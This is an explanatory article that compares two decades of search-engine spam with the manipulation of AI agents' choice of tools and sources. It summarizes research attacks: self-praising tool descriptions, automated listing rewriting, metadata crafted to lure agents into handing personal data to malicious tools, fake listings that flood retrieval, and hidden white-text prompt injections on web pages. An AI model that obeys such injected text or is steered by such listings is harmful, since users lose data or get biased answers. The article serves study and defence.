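# What two decades of search-engine spam teach about agents selecting tools and sources

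## What do search results and an agent's list of tools have in common?

Search spam is content, links or whole websites made to rank higher in search results than their usefulness deserves. It appeared in the mid-1990s, and search companies have worked against it ever since. AI agents now face a version of the same problem. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by searching, reading and calling tools. A tool is an external program or service the agent can call, such as a weather service or a mail account. Often many tools could do the same job, and the agent chooses among them largely by reading text that the tools' own developers wrote.

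### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent for tomorrow's weather in Tokyo. The model has no live weather data, so it needs a tool. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers now download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

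Under MCP, a developer runs a server that offers one or more tools and supplies a name, a list of inputs and usually a description for each. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, a location. The model can't see the code behind the tool, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) points out, but the model's choice determines which code runs. The wording matters because this description covers only current weather, so for a request about tomorrow, a careful model would look for a tool that offers a forecast. The listing doesn't show whether a tool works as described.

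Developers publish their tools in registries, public catalogues where users and agents find them. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered listings from 17 registries, traced them to 124,267 separate servers and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the servers' source code. Of the tools they could sort by function, 74.1% had at least 20 alternatives in the same group. That share is probably a little high, because in a check of 200 sampled tools only 85% of the pairs within a group were comparable. Li and colleagues found 639 distinct listings for weather alone in five registries.

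Many entries in any catalogue don't work, though. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes a test of 400 servers drawn at random from a census of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed a connection, and 37.5% never started. If about half of the 639 weather tools are unusable too, some 300 remain, which is still far more than anyone would compare by hand.

A model can't sensibly read hundreds of listings for every request either. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation, reports that tool definitions from five common work servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) can take up about 55,000 tokens, or word fragments, before the model starts work. It also reports that the model gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Selection therefore starts with retrieval, which cuts a large collection to a few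 candidates for the model to read.

In Anthropic's version, the model at first has only a search function and any tools the developer chose to keep visible. It writes a query, perhaps "weather forecast". The software matches the query against the text of the tool definitions and returns the three to five best matches. The model then picks one to call. The agent's software sends the server the tool's name and an argument such as "Tokyo", the server sends back some text, and the model uses that text to write an answer.

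The catalogue in this arrangement can hold up to 10,000 tools, according to a separate guide from Anthropic, and somebody has already connected them. Users usually find servers to connect by browsing or searching a registry. So selection can happen twice, first when a person (or an agent with permission to install things) chooses a server from the registry, and again when the model picks among the connected tools.

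Skills work in a similar way. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. The listing for *MCP Best Practices* on the skill registry ClawHub begins "Use this skill whenever building MCP servers" and goes on to give a long list of other occasions. The developer has written the conditions under which an agent should choose the developer's own work. That isn't dishonest, but it is odd to treat those conditions as evidence that the agent should choose the skill.

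### From a query to a click

A search engine gets from a query to a page in a similar way. A crawler, a program that follows links across the web, fetches copies of pages, and the engine builds an index of which words occur on which pages. When someone types "weather Tokyo tomorrow", the engine finds the pages that match, scores them with a formula whose exact details it keeps secret, and shows the top ten or so. The searcher then clicks on one. Albert Bifet and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), thought that finding matching pages was relatively easy and choosing the best 10 or 20 was difficult. With 639 weather tools, too, finding matches is relatively easy and choosing the best ones is difficult.

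The standard early account of how people manipulate that choice comes from the same workshop. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), split a page's score into relevance, meaning how well its text matches the query, and importance, meaning how popular the page is whatever the query. Engines often infer importance from links, as Google's PageRank does. For relevance, engines of the time used variants of a formula called TFIDF:

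$$\text{TFIDF}(p,q)=\sum_{t \in p,\; t \in q}\text{TF}(t)\cdot\text{IDF}(t)$$

Here $p$ is the page, $q$ the query and $t$ a word that occurs in both. TF is the share of the page's words that are $t$. IDF is the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain $t$, so rare words count for more. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. It occurs in 4 of 40 documents, so its IDF is 10, and the page scores 2 for the query "apple". If the page's owner pastes in the word another 20 times, TF rises to 26/50 and the score rises to 5.2, although the page is no more useful.

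Agents can now search for tools using a later formula of the same kind. One of the two tool search variants Anthropic offers ranks tools with BM25, which gives less credit to each further repetition of a word.

In both web search and tool selection, the candidates' owners write much of the text the system uses to judge them. The owners gain when the system picks their candidates, and they can see what gets picked and rewrite their text to match. *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, in Computing Reviews, adds that the web is hard to defend because extra content costs almost nothing to create and there is no central authority on which to base a system of trust. MCP does have an official registry, but according to Model Context Protocol, other catalogues are expected to copy new entries from it on a schedule, for example once an hour.

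### Boosting and hiding

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide spam techniques into those that raise a page's rank and those that only hide how it was raised. Spammers hide this because a visitor who sees a block of repeated words will leave, and an editor at the search company who sees it may remove the page.

Keyword stuffing is the simplest way to boost a page's ranking. The page's author repeats the words that searchers type, or lists them in a part of the page that browsers don't display, such as a keywords tag that reads "buy, cheap, cameras, lens, accessories, nikon, canon". A link farm makes a page seem important instead. The spammer creates a group of pages only to link to one target page, and an engine that counts links then treats the target as popular. Around 2005, the second result on a major search engine for "Kaiser pharmacy" was a page on a spam site called techdictionary.com.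 The site repeated a few lines of real content across thousands of pages, which linked to dozens of other pages.

Cloaking and redirection hide a keyword-stuffed page from human visitors while letting search engines index it. With cloaking, the web server recognises a search crawler by its network address or by the name the crawler gives, then sends it the stuffed page and sends human visitors a clean one. With redirection, the server sends everyone the stuffed page, which the crawler indexes, but a visitor's browser jumps to a different address as soon as the page loads.

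These methods came in roughly this order:

- 1996: The *Boston Herald* uses the word "spamdexing" for sites that load their pages with hundreds of irrelevant terms.
- Around 2000: Search engines lean more on links, and spammers respond with link farms. Falling prices for domains and hosting soon make large farms affordable.
- 2005: Google, Yahoo and MSN Search back a "nofollow" label that tells engines to give a link no credit. Their target is spam in blog comments.
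- 2006: Google removes BMW's German site from its results for using doorway pages, which exist only to rank well and pass visitors on.
- 2009: Google states that its web ranking ignores the keywords tag.
- 2011: Google's Panda update demotes low-quality pages that publishers turn out in bulk.
- 2014: Google starts removing private blog networks, groups of sites that spammers often build on expired domains to supply links.
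- 2026: Language models write and rewrite pages in bulk, work that used to take hired writers or synonym-swapping software.

Early estimates of how much of the web was spam are less reliable than they look. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three, all from crawls in 2002 and 2003. For two of them, researchers inspected random samples of pages and judged 6.9% and 8.1% to be spam. The third found spam on 18% of sites, but its sample took equal numbers of sites from 20 bands, each holding the same share of the web's total link score. A band of 86 top sites therefore counted as much as a band of 5 million obscure ones. So the 18% is closer to the share of link-based importance that spammers had captured than to the share of sites they ran, which arguably makes it more useful to someone concerned with rankings.

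Nobody has a comparable figure for tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* comes nearest, with a check for copied text that found no near-identical descriptions by different authors among 2,766 tools on 195 working servers. The techdictionary kind of spam, one text copied a thousand times, doesn't show up there. But the sample is small, and the check might well miss a spammer who had a language model reword each copy.

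### Where an agent differs from a searcher

A searcher gets ten links and can skip a bad one, as most people did with the Kaiser pharmacy page after a glance. An agent often picks one tool and uses it immediately, so a tool with only a slight edge over the others may get the whole request.

The agent then acts on what it chose. A wrong forecast for Tokyo does little harm, but the agent uses the same procedure to select tools that send email or place orders. Tang and colleagues describe 18 tools from different servers that all send a message through Gmail. Some of the projects behind them had no stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like, and one had 1,015. The most neglected had not been updated for 480 days. An agent that picks one of these tools gives it the text of the message, and quite possibly access to the mailbox.

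Often no person looks at an agent's list of tools. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Even when the user is asked to approve a call to `get_weather` for Tokyo, the request doesn't show which tools the model passed over. A spammer therefore has less to hide. Web spammers used white text on a white background so that people wouldn't see it, but there is no need to disguise a tool description that only a model reads. Some web spam was already written this way. Gilad Mishne, David Carmel and Ronny Lempel observed in the 2005 workshop's *Proceedings* that comment spammers wrote only for crawlers and expected nobody to click on their links.

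The last difference has no real precedent in search. A formula like TFIDF only counts words, so the sentence "rank this page first" on a page adds four words to the count. A language model may treat the same sentence as a request. Text placed in content to make a model treat it as an instruction is called prompt injection, and the content can be a tool description, a web page or a tool's output. Descriptions and commands can be hard to separate, since a phrase like "use this skill whenever" in the ClawHub listing is both a fair description of the skill's purpose and a command.

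### Optimisation, deception and malware

People who try to get a tool or page selected want quite different things, and discussions of manipulation tend to run them together.

Some developers only want the right users to find their tools. Anthropic advises developers that a name like `search_slack_messages` will surface for more requests than `query_slack`, and that a description with specific keywords will match more queries than a generic one. This is search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of changing a site so that it ranks higher, applied to tools. Whether it counts as spam depends on which of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definitions one uses. Their main definition covers actions meant to win an "unjustifiably favorable" relevance or importance, given the page's true value. A clearer name for a tool that does search Slack messages doesn't fit that definition. But they also call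 any action spam if it aims to boost rank "without improving the true value of a page". Renaming a tool could then count as spam, because it doesn't change the tool's code, and so could a good deal of ordinary editing. The main definition is more useful for tools, because a description that helps a model see what a tool does improves the model's choice.

Promotion becomes deceptive when a tool's description claims more than the tool delivers. For example, a weather tool might call itself the official and most accurate source when it is neither. It may still return a usable forecast, but its developer gains usage, fees or advertising income that should have gone to a better tool.

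For attackers who deliver malware, getting a page or tool selected is only the first step. *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (2012) distinguished the best case on the web, in which spammers collect undeserved advertising money, from the worst, in which they try to install malicious software on the visitor's machine. With an agent, the worst case takes fewer steps. In a March post on its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a single injected instruction could make any agent with unrestrained access to a computer's command line leak data. Users also routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole combination and can't be assessed one server at a time.

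A registry needs separate checks for the two kinds of abuse. A code scan would pass the weather tool with the boastful description, because the tool does nothing harmful, and a filter for exaggerated descriptions would pass a malicious tool whose description is modest and plausible.

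## How far can a listing's own description sway an agent's choice of tool or service?

A listing's own description can sway an agent's choice considerably, at least when several tools could do the job equally well. In experiments since 2025, adding one sentence of self-praise often raised a tool from an equal share of requests to most of them. The gain depends heavily on which model is choosing, and a tool's position in the list can matter as much as anything its developer writes.

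### Two copies of the same tool

The simplest test gives a model the same tool twice and changes one of the two descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*. They used 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that pairs each request with one tool able to meet it. They added a second copy of each tool, edited its description, and changed nothing else except to put a 1 or 2 at the end of the names. They ran each pair in both orders because models tend to favour certain positions. A version scored when the model called it with the right arguments and made no faulty call to it. The model could call both versions or neither, so the two scores don't add up to 100%.

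The table gives the edited copy's score divided by the original's, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, with a request to be called | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claim that Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
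| Example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added translation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

A person choosing software might also prefer an actively maintained tool, but could check when it was last updated, which a model that sees only the listing can't do. Some of the models' preferences are hard to defend on any grounds. For GPT-4.1, a bare statement that the tool was maintained gave a ratio of 4.8, while the same statement had no effect on Qwen.

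The study's headline figure, that edited tools get over ten times more use, is easy to misread because it compares the edited copy with the original, not with the copy's own use before editing. GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy with the combined edits in 75.6% of trials and the original in 6.2%, so the edited copy took about 92% of the correct uses. Two identical tools would be expected to get half each, so the edits slightly less than double the copy's share and cut the original's by about 85%.

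The combined edit also works less well on other models, perhaps because Faghih and colleagues assembled it from edits that had worked on these two. Across ten models, it beat the original description by about 3 to 1, while the single sentence with a claim of effectiveness and a request to call the tool won by about 11 to 1. The oddest result came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The single sentence won 87.2% to 0.0% in correct uses, but the combined edit, which contains the same sentence, won only 45.4% to 37.8%.

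### What a gain does to five equal tools

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) moved to five competing tools and automated the rewriting. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real services and 100 user requests for each. An attacking model reads all five listings and proposes a new name and description for one of them. The agent's model then handles the requests, and the attacking model receives the share of requests that went to its tool, along with the history of earlier attempts. After up to ten rounds, the attacker keeps the best version. A company does much the same when it tests two versions of an advertisement, provided the platform gives it usage figures.

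Suppose five equivalent weather tools split 1,000 requests a day equally, 200 each. On DeepSeek Chat, the model most vulnerable to this attack, the average rewritten tool won 81.6% of requests. At that rate, one rewritten tool would get 816 requests a day, and the other four, if they lost equally, would get 46 each, a fall of 77%. On Llama 3.1, the most resistant model, the rewritten tool would get 340 requests and the others 165 each. If the tools charge by the call, their income would change in the same proportions, even though their forecasts are no better or worse than before.

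The study also tried the much cruder method of pasting a fixed block of praise, based on Faghih and colleagues' edits, onto any tool. The last column below is calculated by division and assumes that the remaining requests split evenly.

| Model | No edit | ToolTweak | Fixed praise | Each rival after ToolTweak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 6.6% |
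| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 16.5% |

The fixed praise beat ToolTweak on five of the six models. ToolTweak was at a slight disadvantage because its attacking model had to keep the text plausible, but its figures are the best of ten rounds, while the fixed praise had one try. So a developer who wants this advantage needs no skill, computing budget or knowledge of the agent. The automated attack still reached about 60%, down from about 80%, when the attacker could see neither the users' requests nor the rival listings.

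Skills raise the same commercial issue. On a phone, a default setting usually determines which app opens a link. An agent instead chooses a skill by matching the request against the skills' descriptions, as *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out, so the description serves the same purpose as the default setting.

### Malicious tools and advertising language

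A thief can use the same methods as a marketer. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, optimised listings for tools whose purpose was to collect personal data. They could change the name, the description and the list of inputs. A language model writes a batch of listings, a simulated agent chooses among them and some normal tools, and each draft gets a score:

$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

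Here $p$ is the share of test requests that the draft wins, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the share won by the earlier draft it came from, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to improvement. The highest-scoring drafts become the parents of the next batch. The second term gives a mediocre draft a better chance of selection if it is improving quickly.

The agents worked in ten simulated settings, including finance and IT operations. Each agent had a made-up user profile with 11 personal details and instructions not to disclose them. The malicious tool listed such details among its inputs. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, agents called the malicious tool in 81% to 95% of cases and filled in, on average, 81% to 95% of the inputs the attacker wanted. They also finished the user's task at least 86% of the time, so the user would have had little reason for suspicion.

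The commonly quoted 81–95% range depends on that inside knowledge. A single general-purpose listing for all ten settings succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3, 77% on Llama 3.3, 39% on Qwen2.5 and 23% on GPT-4o-mini. Optimisation also accounts for only part of the success in the 81–95% range. When Mo and colleagues simply asked a language model to write an attractive listing, it succeeded 72% to 90% of the time in the informed setting.

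In *MPMA* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied attackers who want fees or advertising income. They placed one manipulated MCP server among five competitors in Cline, a real program for running agents, and tested eight kinds of server on five models. Adding a blunt superlative to the start of its description won the manipulated server 100% of requests in almost every setting. A person reading the listing would find that suspicious, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles (authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal). A genetic algorithm then mixed and altered the drafts over several rounds, keeping those that looked least suspicious.

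The average success rate across the four styles ranged from 22% on GPT-4o to 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was 63% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The authoritative style, which presents the advertisement as expert advice or a user's recommendation, was the most successful overall, working at least 95% of the time on every model except GPT-4o.

I would not lean on the finer differences, were this a matter for betting.

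Each figure behind those averages comes from ten similar requests, and a model often gave the same answer to all ten. GPT-4o's result for the exaggerated style, for instance, was 100% on web search, 10% on weather and zero on the other six servers. The baseline of one in six is also based on the assumption that models would choose evenly among unedited servers, but models that favour certain positions don't.

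If every provider adds praise, the advantage should disappear, and the five weather tools would be back at 200 requests each. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma: each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if they all add it, their effort gains them nothing. The *MPMA* experiment tested something close to this with eight servers that tell the time, six of them manipulated. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plainly described server every time, and their replies stated a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. The experiment covered only one kind of server, so it is weak evidence that praise would stop working once most providers used it.

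### When praise beats a better tool

In all the experiments on equivalent tools, the user gets a working tool whichever one the model picks. Although the choice matters a great deal to the developers whose tools lose out, being swayed by praise hardly affects the user unless the chosen tool is malicious. It would be more worrying if praise could make a model pick a tool that can't do the job.

*Advertising to Agents* (May 2026) directly tests how a listing's description affects an agent's choice, and provides the cleanest measurement of the effect of praise alone. It used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each trial showed two listings in both orders and required the model to call exactly one. The praise consisted of superlatives, claims of popularity, expert endorsements or promised results, and a script checked that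 it contained no numbers, units or words about capability.

All four kinds together raised a tool's share by 44 percentage points on nano and 43 on mini. On three further applications that Wang held out until the analysis was fixed, the gains were 35 and 31 points. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised a tool's share about as much as adding a single superlative. This removes most of the incentive to supply facts, since superlatives are easier to write.

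Wang then attached the praise to a tool that couldn't do what the user asked. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however lavish the praise. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the request was to handle a 300 MB file, and one tool was limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

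The larger model was just as easily swayed by praise when the tools were equal, but it made far fewer of these mistakes, and none on the held-out applications. A comparison of two models can't settle much, but the result makes sense. A more capable model should be better at recognizing that a tool won't work, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be better at ignoring praise when both tools would work.

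Layout also affects which tool an agent picks. When the listings gave each tool's limits in separate labelled fields and left out the sales text, nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the listings were in ordinary prose and praised the weaker tool. Somebody would still have to check that the fields were true.

### Bias without an attacker

Even without manipulation, models don't split requests evenly between identical tools. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of a tool with the same description, and it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second copy correctly. In Wang's tests, both GPT-5.4 models favored the first of two identical listings by about 72 points, a larger effect than that of praise.

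Models differ in which position they favour. In earlier exploratory trials, Wang found that OpenAI's models and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first of two neutral listings 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time and so favoured the second. Order also matters less when one tool suits the task better. Nano's preference for the first position vanished whenever one of the tools covered the wrong region or language.

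A developer can't normally choose a tool's place in the list, but the software that retrieves tools can. If it lists results from best match to worst, a good match helps a tool twice, by getting it onto the list and by putting it in a favoured place. Search engines have a similar effect on people, who mostly click near the top. The effect is easier to remedy with an agent, because software can shuffle the list for each request without making the results look disorganised to a user.

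Evidence on brands is more limited. In the closest test, Faghih and colleagues added the names of well-known companies and people to tool descriptions. This raised a tool's use by 9% to 44% relative to its rival with GPT-4.1, but had almost no effect with Qwen2.5-7B. When a description claimed that OpenAI trusted the tool, o4-mini chose it 76.0% of the time and its rival 8.8%. The tests measured responses to unsupported claims about brands, not how a model would choose between a real Google service and an equally good one from an unknown firm.

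A user who asks for a particular provider's tool may not get it. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) points out that MCP client software has no mandatory way to tie the selected tool to the provider the user meant. An attacker can copy the tool's name, and the model then has to tell the two tools apart by their text.

Shopping agents show some of the same tendencies. Wang's review of research on these agents cites *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) as finding that they favour certain positions on the page, which differ from model to model, and penalise products tagged "sponsored". The review also cites experiments in which prices, ratings and small nudges changed what agents bought, and others in which agents' treatment of sponsored products depended on whom their instructions said they served.

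Sponsorship also carries a penalty in tool selection. In Wang's exploratory trials, a "Sponsored" label cut the selection share of the tool with sales-heavy text by 26 to 34 points on four of five models, but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model, Claude. Honest labelling therefore works on most of these models, but it puts providers who disclose sponsorship at a disadvantage, because a provider who praises its own tool and pays nobody gets no label.

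### Longer lists and newer models

Most of these experiments offered two to eight tools, and many used models that are now old. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, October 2026) repeated two of the attacks with 10 and 20 tools on the list. It tuned the wording on Llama 3.3 where the attack called for tuning, then also tested it on models not used for tuning, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.8.

Both attacks succeeded somewhat less often when the list of tools was longer. On one set of tools, going from 10 tools to 20 lowered the success rate of the Attractive Metadata Attack from 73% to 72%, and that of the advertising wording from 43% to 34%. Part of the drop may be unrelated to persuasion, since models choose worse from longer lists anyway.

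The lists normally held one genuine tool suited to the request, the attacker's version of it, and various tools for other jobs. An unedited copy of the genuine tool might therefore be chosen about half the time. By that standard, 72% is a real gain, but the advertising wording's 34% to 43% is hard to distinguish from no effect. The original study found 92% on Gemini, so the advertising results don't seem to generalize well.

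Newer models were not clearly safer. Depending on the set of tools, the Attractive Metadata Attack succeeded 64% to 67% of the time on GPT-5 and 51% to 74% of the time on Qwen3.8. A stronger attack designed by Dai and colleagues succeeded 90% to 92% of the time on GPT-5, more often than on the model they had tuned it on. Its success rate rose to 95% when the attacker published three listings instead of one.

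These experiments include four models released in 2026 (Qwen3.8, the two small GPT-5.4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6), but not the strongest models of late 2026. Claude was the least affected of the five models in Wang's exploratory trials, although it still chose the sales-heavy listing 68% of the time. The tests are also artificial because they mostly record the model's first choice. A working agent that gets an error from a 5 MB tool can try the other one, so some bad choices would waste only a few seconds, but a malicious tool has the user's data after the first call.

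### Keeping genuine tools off the list

Everything so far concerns the model's final choice from a list that includes genuine tools. An attacker can also target the earlier retrieval stage, which produces that list. If no genuine tool reaches the list, the model cannot choose one, however good its judgement.

Many retrieval systems use embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions, and it places texts with similar meanings close together. The system embeds the user's request and every listing, then returns the listings nearest to the request, often five of them. A common measure of distance between two points $u$ and $v$, scaled to length 1, is

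$$d(u,v) = 1 - u \cdot v$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. To shut out the genuine tools, an attacker needs five listings that are all closer to the request than the nearest genuine one.

*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) shows how to do that with relatively few listings. Requests for one task, such as tomorrow's weather, cluster in the same region of the embedding space, so a well-placed listing can be close to many of them. A language model writes thousands of candidate listings, each to suit a random group of sample requests. The method then picks the candidate that is close to the most requests, and repeats this until every sample request has five fakes nearby. The attacker doesn't need the real system's embedding model, because a substitute approximates the distances well enough.

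An attacker needed an average of 145 fake listings to cover a task in a catalogue of 11,759 genuine tools. For requests not used to build the attack, the fakes filled all five of the agent's options 91% of the time, and the agent called one of them about 95% of the time. The choice of model made almost no difference, as expected when every option belongs to the attacker. The attack depended on placement. When Jawad and Brunel added 200 fakes without choosing where to place them, agents called one in at most 1% of cases.

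Even with only ten fakes, the agent called one of them 81% of the time, although they filled the whole list only 61% of the time. On a small catalogue of 199 tools, ten listings written by ToolTweak or the Attractive Metadata Attack won nearly as many calls from GPT-4o as ten from ToolFlood (75% and 77%, against 77%). The first two attacks hid the genuine tools much less often, though, so a more careful model would still have had a chance to choose one.

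This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many fake identities to gain influence in a system that counts them. Jawad and Brunel tried six defences, and the most effective limited each publisher to two places on the list. Fakes could then never fill all five places, and their share of calls fell from 85% to 41%. But a single account published every fake in that test. New accounts cost little or nothing in the open catalogues the attack targets, so a patient attacker could get around the limit by using several.

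It is less clear how many agents are exposed. According to *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), the leading agent systems from OpenAI and Anthropic search their tools with BM25 or text patterns, which match words instead of comparing embeddings. Adding BM25 to an embedding search hardly helped against ToolFlood (the fakes still got 84% of calls), but that result doesn't cover BM25 alone. Against a search that used only BM25, an attacker would probably go back to something like keyword stuffing.

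The fakes also have to be in the collection the agent searches. An agent that looks for tools in a public registry is exposed to anything a stranger publishes there. One that searches only the tools its user has connected is much better protected, as long as the user is careful about what to connect. But one MCP server can offer many tools, so a single bad server could add many fakes.

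## How far can a web page sway what a model cites or recommends?

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, and an agent that searches it has no list of sources its user has vetted. A manipulated page can sway the answer a great deal once the model reads it, but measured success rates range from about 0.2% to 77%. Most of that gap comes from whether the researchers made the page compete for a place in the search results or put it there themselves.

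### Hidden text on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested two commercial AI search services, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They filled 50 dummy pages on their own domain with invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked the services to recommend something from that domain. On some pages they added a prompt injection in tiny white text, telling the model that one product was the best and that it should mention no other.

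With two invented cameras and no injection, Bing always recommended both. When one camera's page contained an injection, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the favoured camera every time, so the advantage came from recommending the other less often. When the invented cameras competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, injections raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

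The same researchers tested plugins, an early kind of tool, with GPT-4 and Claude 3. Wildly exaggerated descriptions made the models up to 7.2 times as likely to select a plugin as a comparable rival. Ordinary praise, such as a claim to be the best news source on the internet, wasn't enough to sway them, although one sentence of such praise was often enough in the tool experiments of 2025 and 2026.

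An injection on one page can also promote another page. In a test with invented newspapers, text injected into an unrelated page made Bing cite only the promoted newspaper in up to 25% of attempts. In 80% of those successes, Bing's answer never mentioned the page with the injection, so the newspaper's owner could plausibly deny involvement.

Nestaas and colleagues had four sellers compete for a recommendation and varied how many added an injection. A seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But each injection is an instruction to ignore the other sellers, so the model can't obey them all. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often recommended nothing when several sellers attacked. This is a harsher prisoner's dilemma than the one among the weather tools, where the agent still has to call one of the five. A search engine can recommend fewer products or none, which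 can leave all four sellers worse off than before anyone attacked and the user without a recommendation.

The researchers acknowledged a weakness in these tests. Their dummy pages would never have ranked in an ordinary search, so the prompts told the engine where to look. In one test they left out that instruction and put an injection in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which was already among the top results for the laboratory's name. Perplexity repeated the footnote's claim that GitHub was the most reliable source on the laboratory. Both services also often left out the laboratory's main website, even though it was the highest-ranked result. Most spammers don't control a top result, but the attack is realistic for someone who does.

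### A thousand spam pages that mostly vanished

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SEO-Bench, from spam pages that already ranked on Google. They ran 11,800 searches, collected the top 50 results for each, and used classifiers to pick out pages that relied on one of five old techniques: cloaking, redirection, keyword stuffing, link farms, and semantic confusion, which mixes promotion of something illicit into copied legitimate text. They kept 200 examples of each technique, for a total of 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a search query and a spam page that ranked for it.

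They then put the same queries to nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and reported that the systems blocked 99.78% of the spam. That figure combines the average blocking rates of three stages:

$$1-(1-0.157)(1-0.982)(1-0.852)\approx 0.9978$$

Out of 1,000 spam pages, 157 drop out because the system doesn't run a search. It doesn't retrieve about 828 of the other 843, and it cites about 2 of the remaining 15.

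Individual systems differed from the average. By the same calculation, Komo, a small commercial service, let through about 1.6% of the spam and Perplexity 0.6%, while ChatGPT cited none of it. The 85.2% for the last stage is the least reliable of the three rates. For some systems it is based on a handful of pages, and for ChatGPT and Gemini it also covers retrieval, because outsiders can't see what those two retrieve.

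There are better reasons to doubt that the systems are good at resisting spam. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. In about three in ten of those cases it refused on safety grounds, which is reasonable given that many of the queries concerned illegal goods. In the rest, it mistook the query for a statement. So for just over half of all the queries, ChatGPT avoided the spam because it misunderstood the user.

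The retrieval stage blocked most of the spam pages, but they were at a disadvantage there. Each page was included in the benchmark because it ranked on Google for one exact query, and most AI search systems reword the user's query before they search. When Chen, Hong and colleagues ran the reworded queries on Google itself, 98.16% failed to return the original spam page, which is close to the 98.2% blocked at the retrieval stage. The rewording could therefore account for nearly the whole effect, even if the AI systems are no better than Google at recognising spam.

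Legitimate pages might well have disappeared too. The benchmark drew on Google's top 50 results, and many AI systems read far fewer pages than that for each question. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) also found that classic search rankings poorly predict what AI engines retrieve. It is therefore hard to know how much of the 98.2% is resistance to spam and how much is ordinary turnover between one search and another. A fairer test would count how many spam pages and how many legitimate pages from the same Google results survive.

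The models tested are also old. The ChatGPT test and the five open-source systems used gpt-4o-mini, and the Gemini test used gemini-1.5. I expect newer models to search more readily, which would remove some of the accidental protection.

A spammer who knows that systems reword queries can prepare for it. Chen, Hong and colleagues designed seven attacks for AI search and built 50 small websites for each, every site promoting a different invented brand:

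| Attack | Change to the site |
|---|---|
| Rewritten-query stuffing | Adds the queries a system is likely to produce when it rewords the user's |
| Internal links | Links the 50 sites to one another |
| Multi-modal resources | Doubles the number of images |
| Nested structure | Adds a further level of subheadings |
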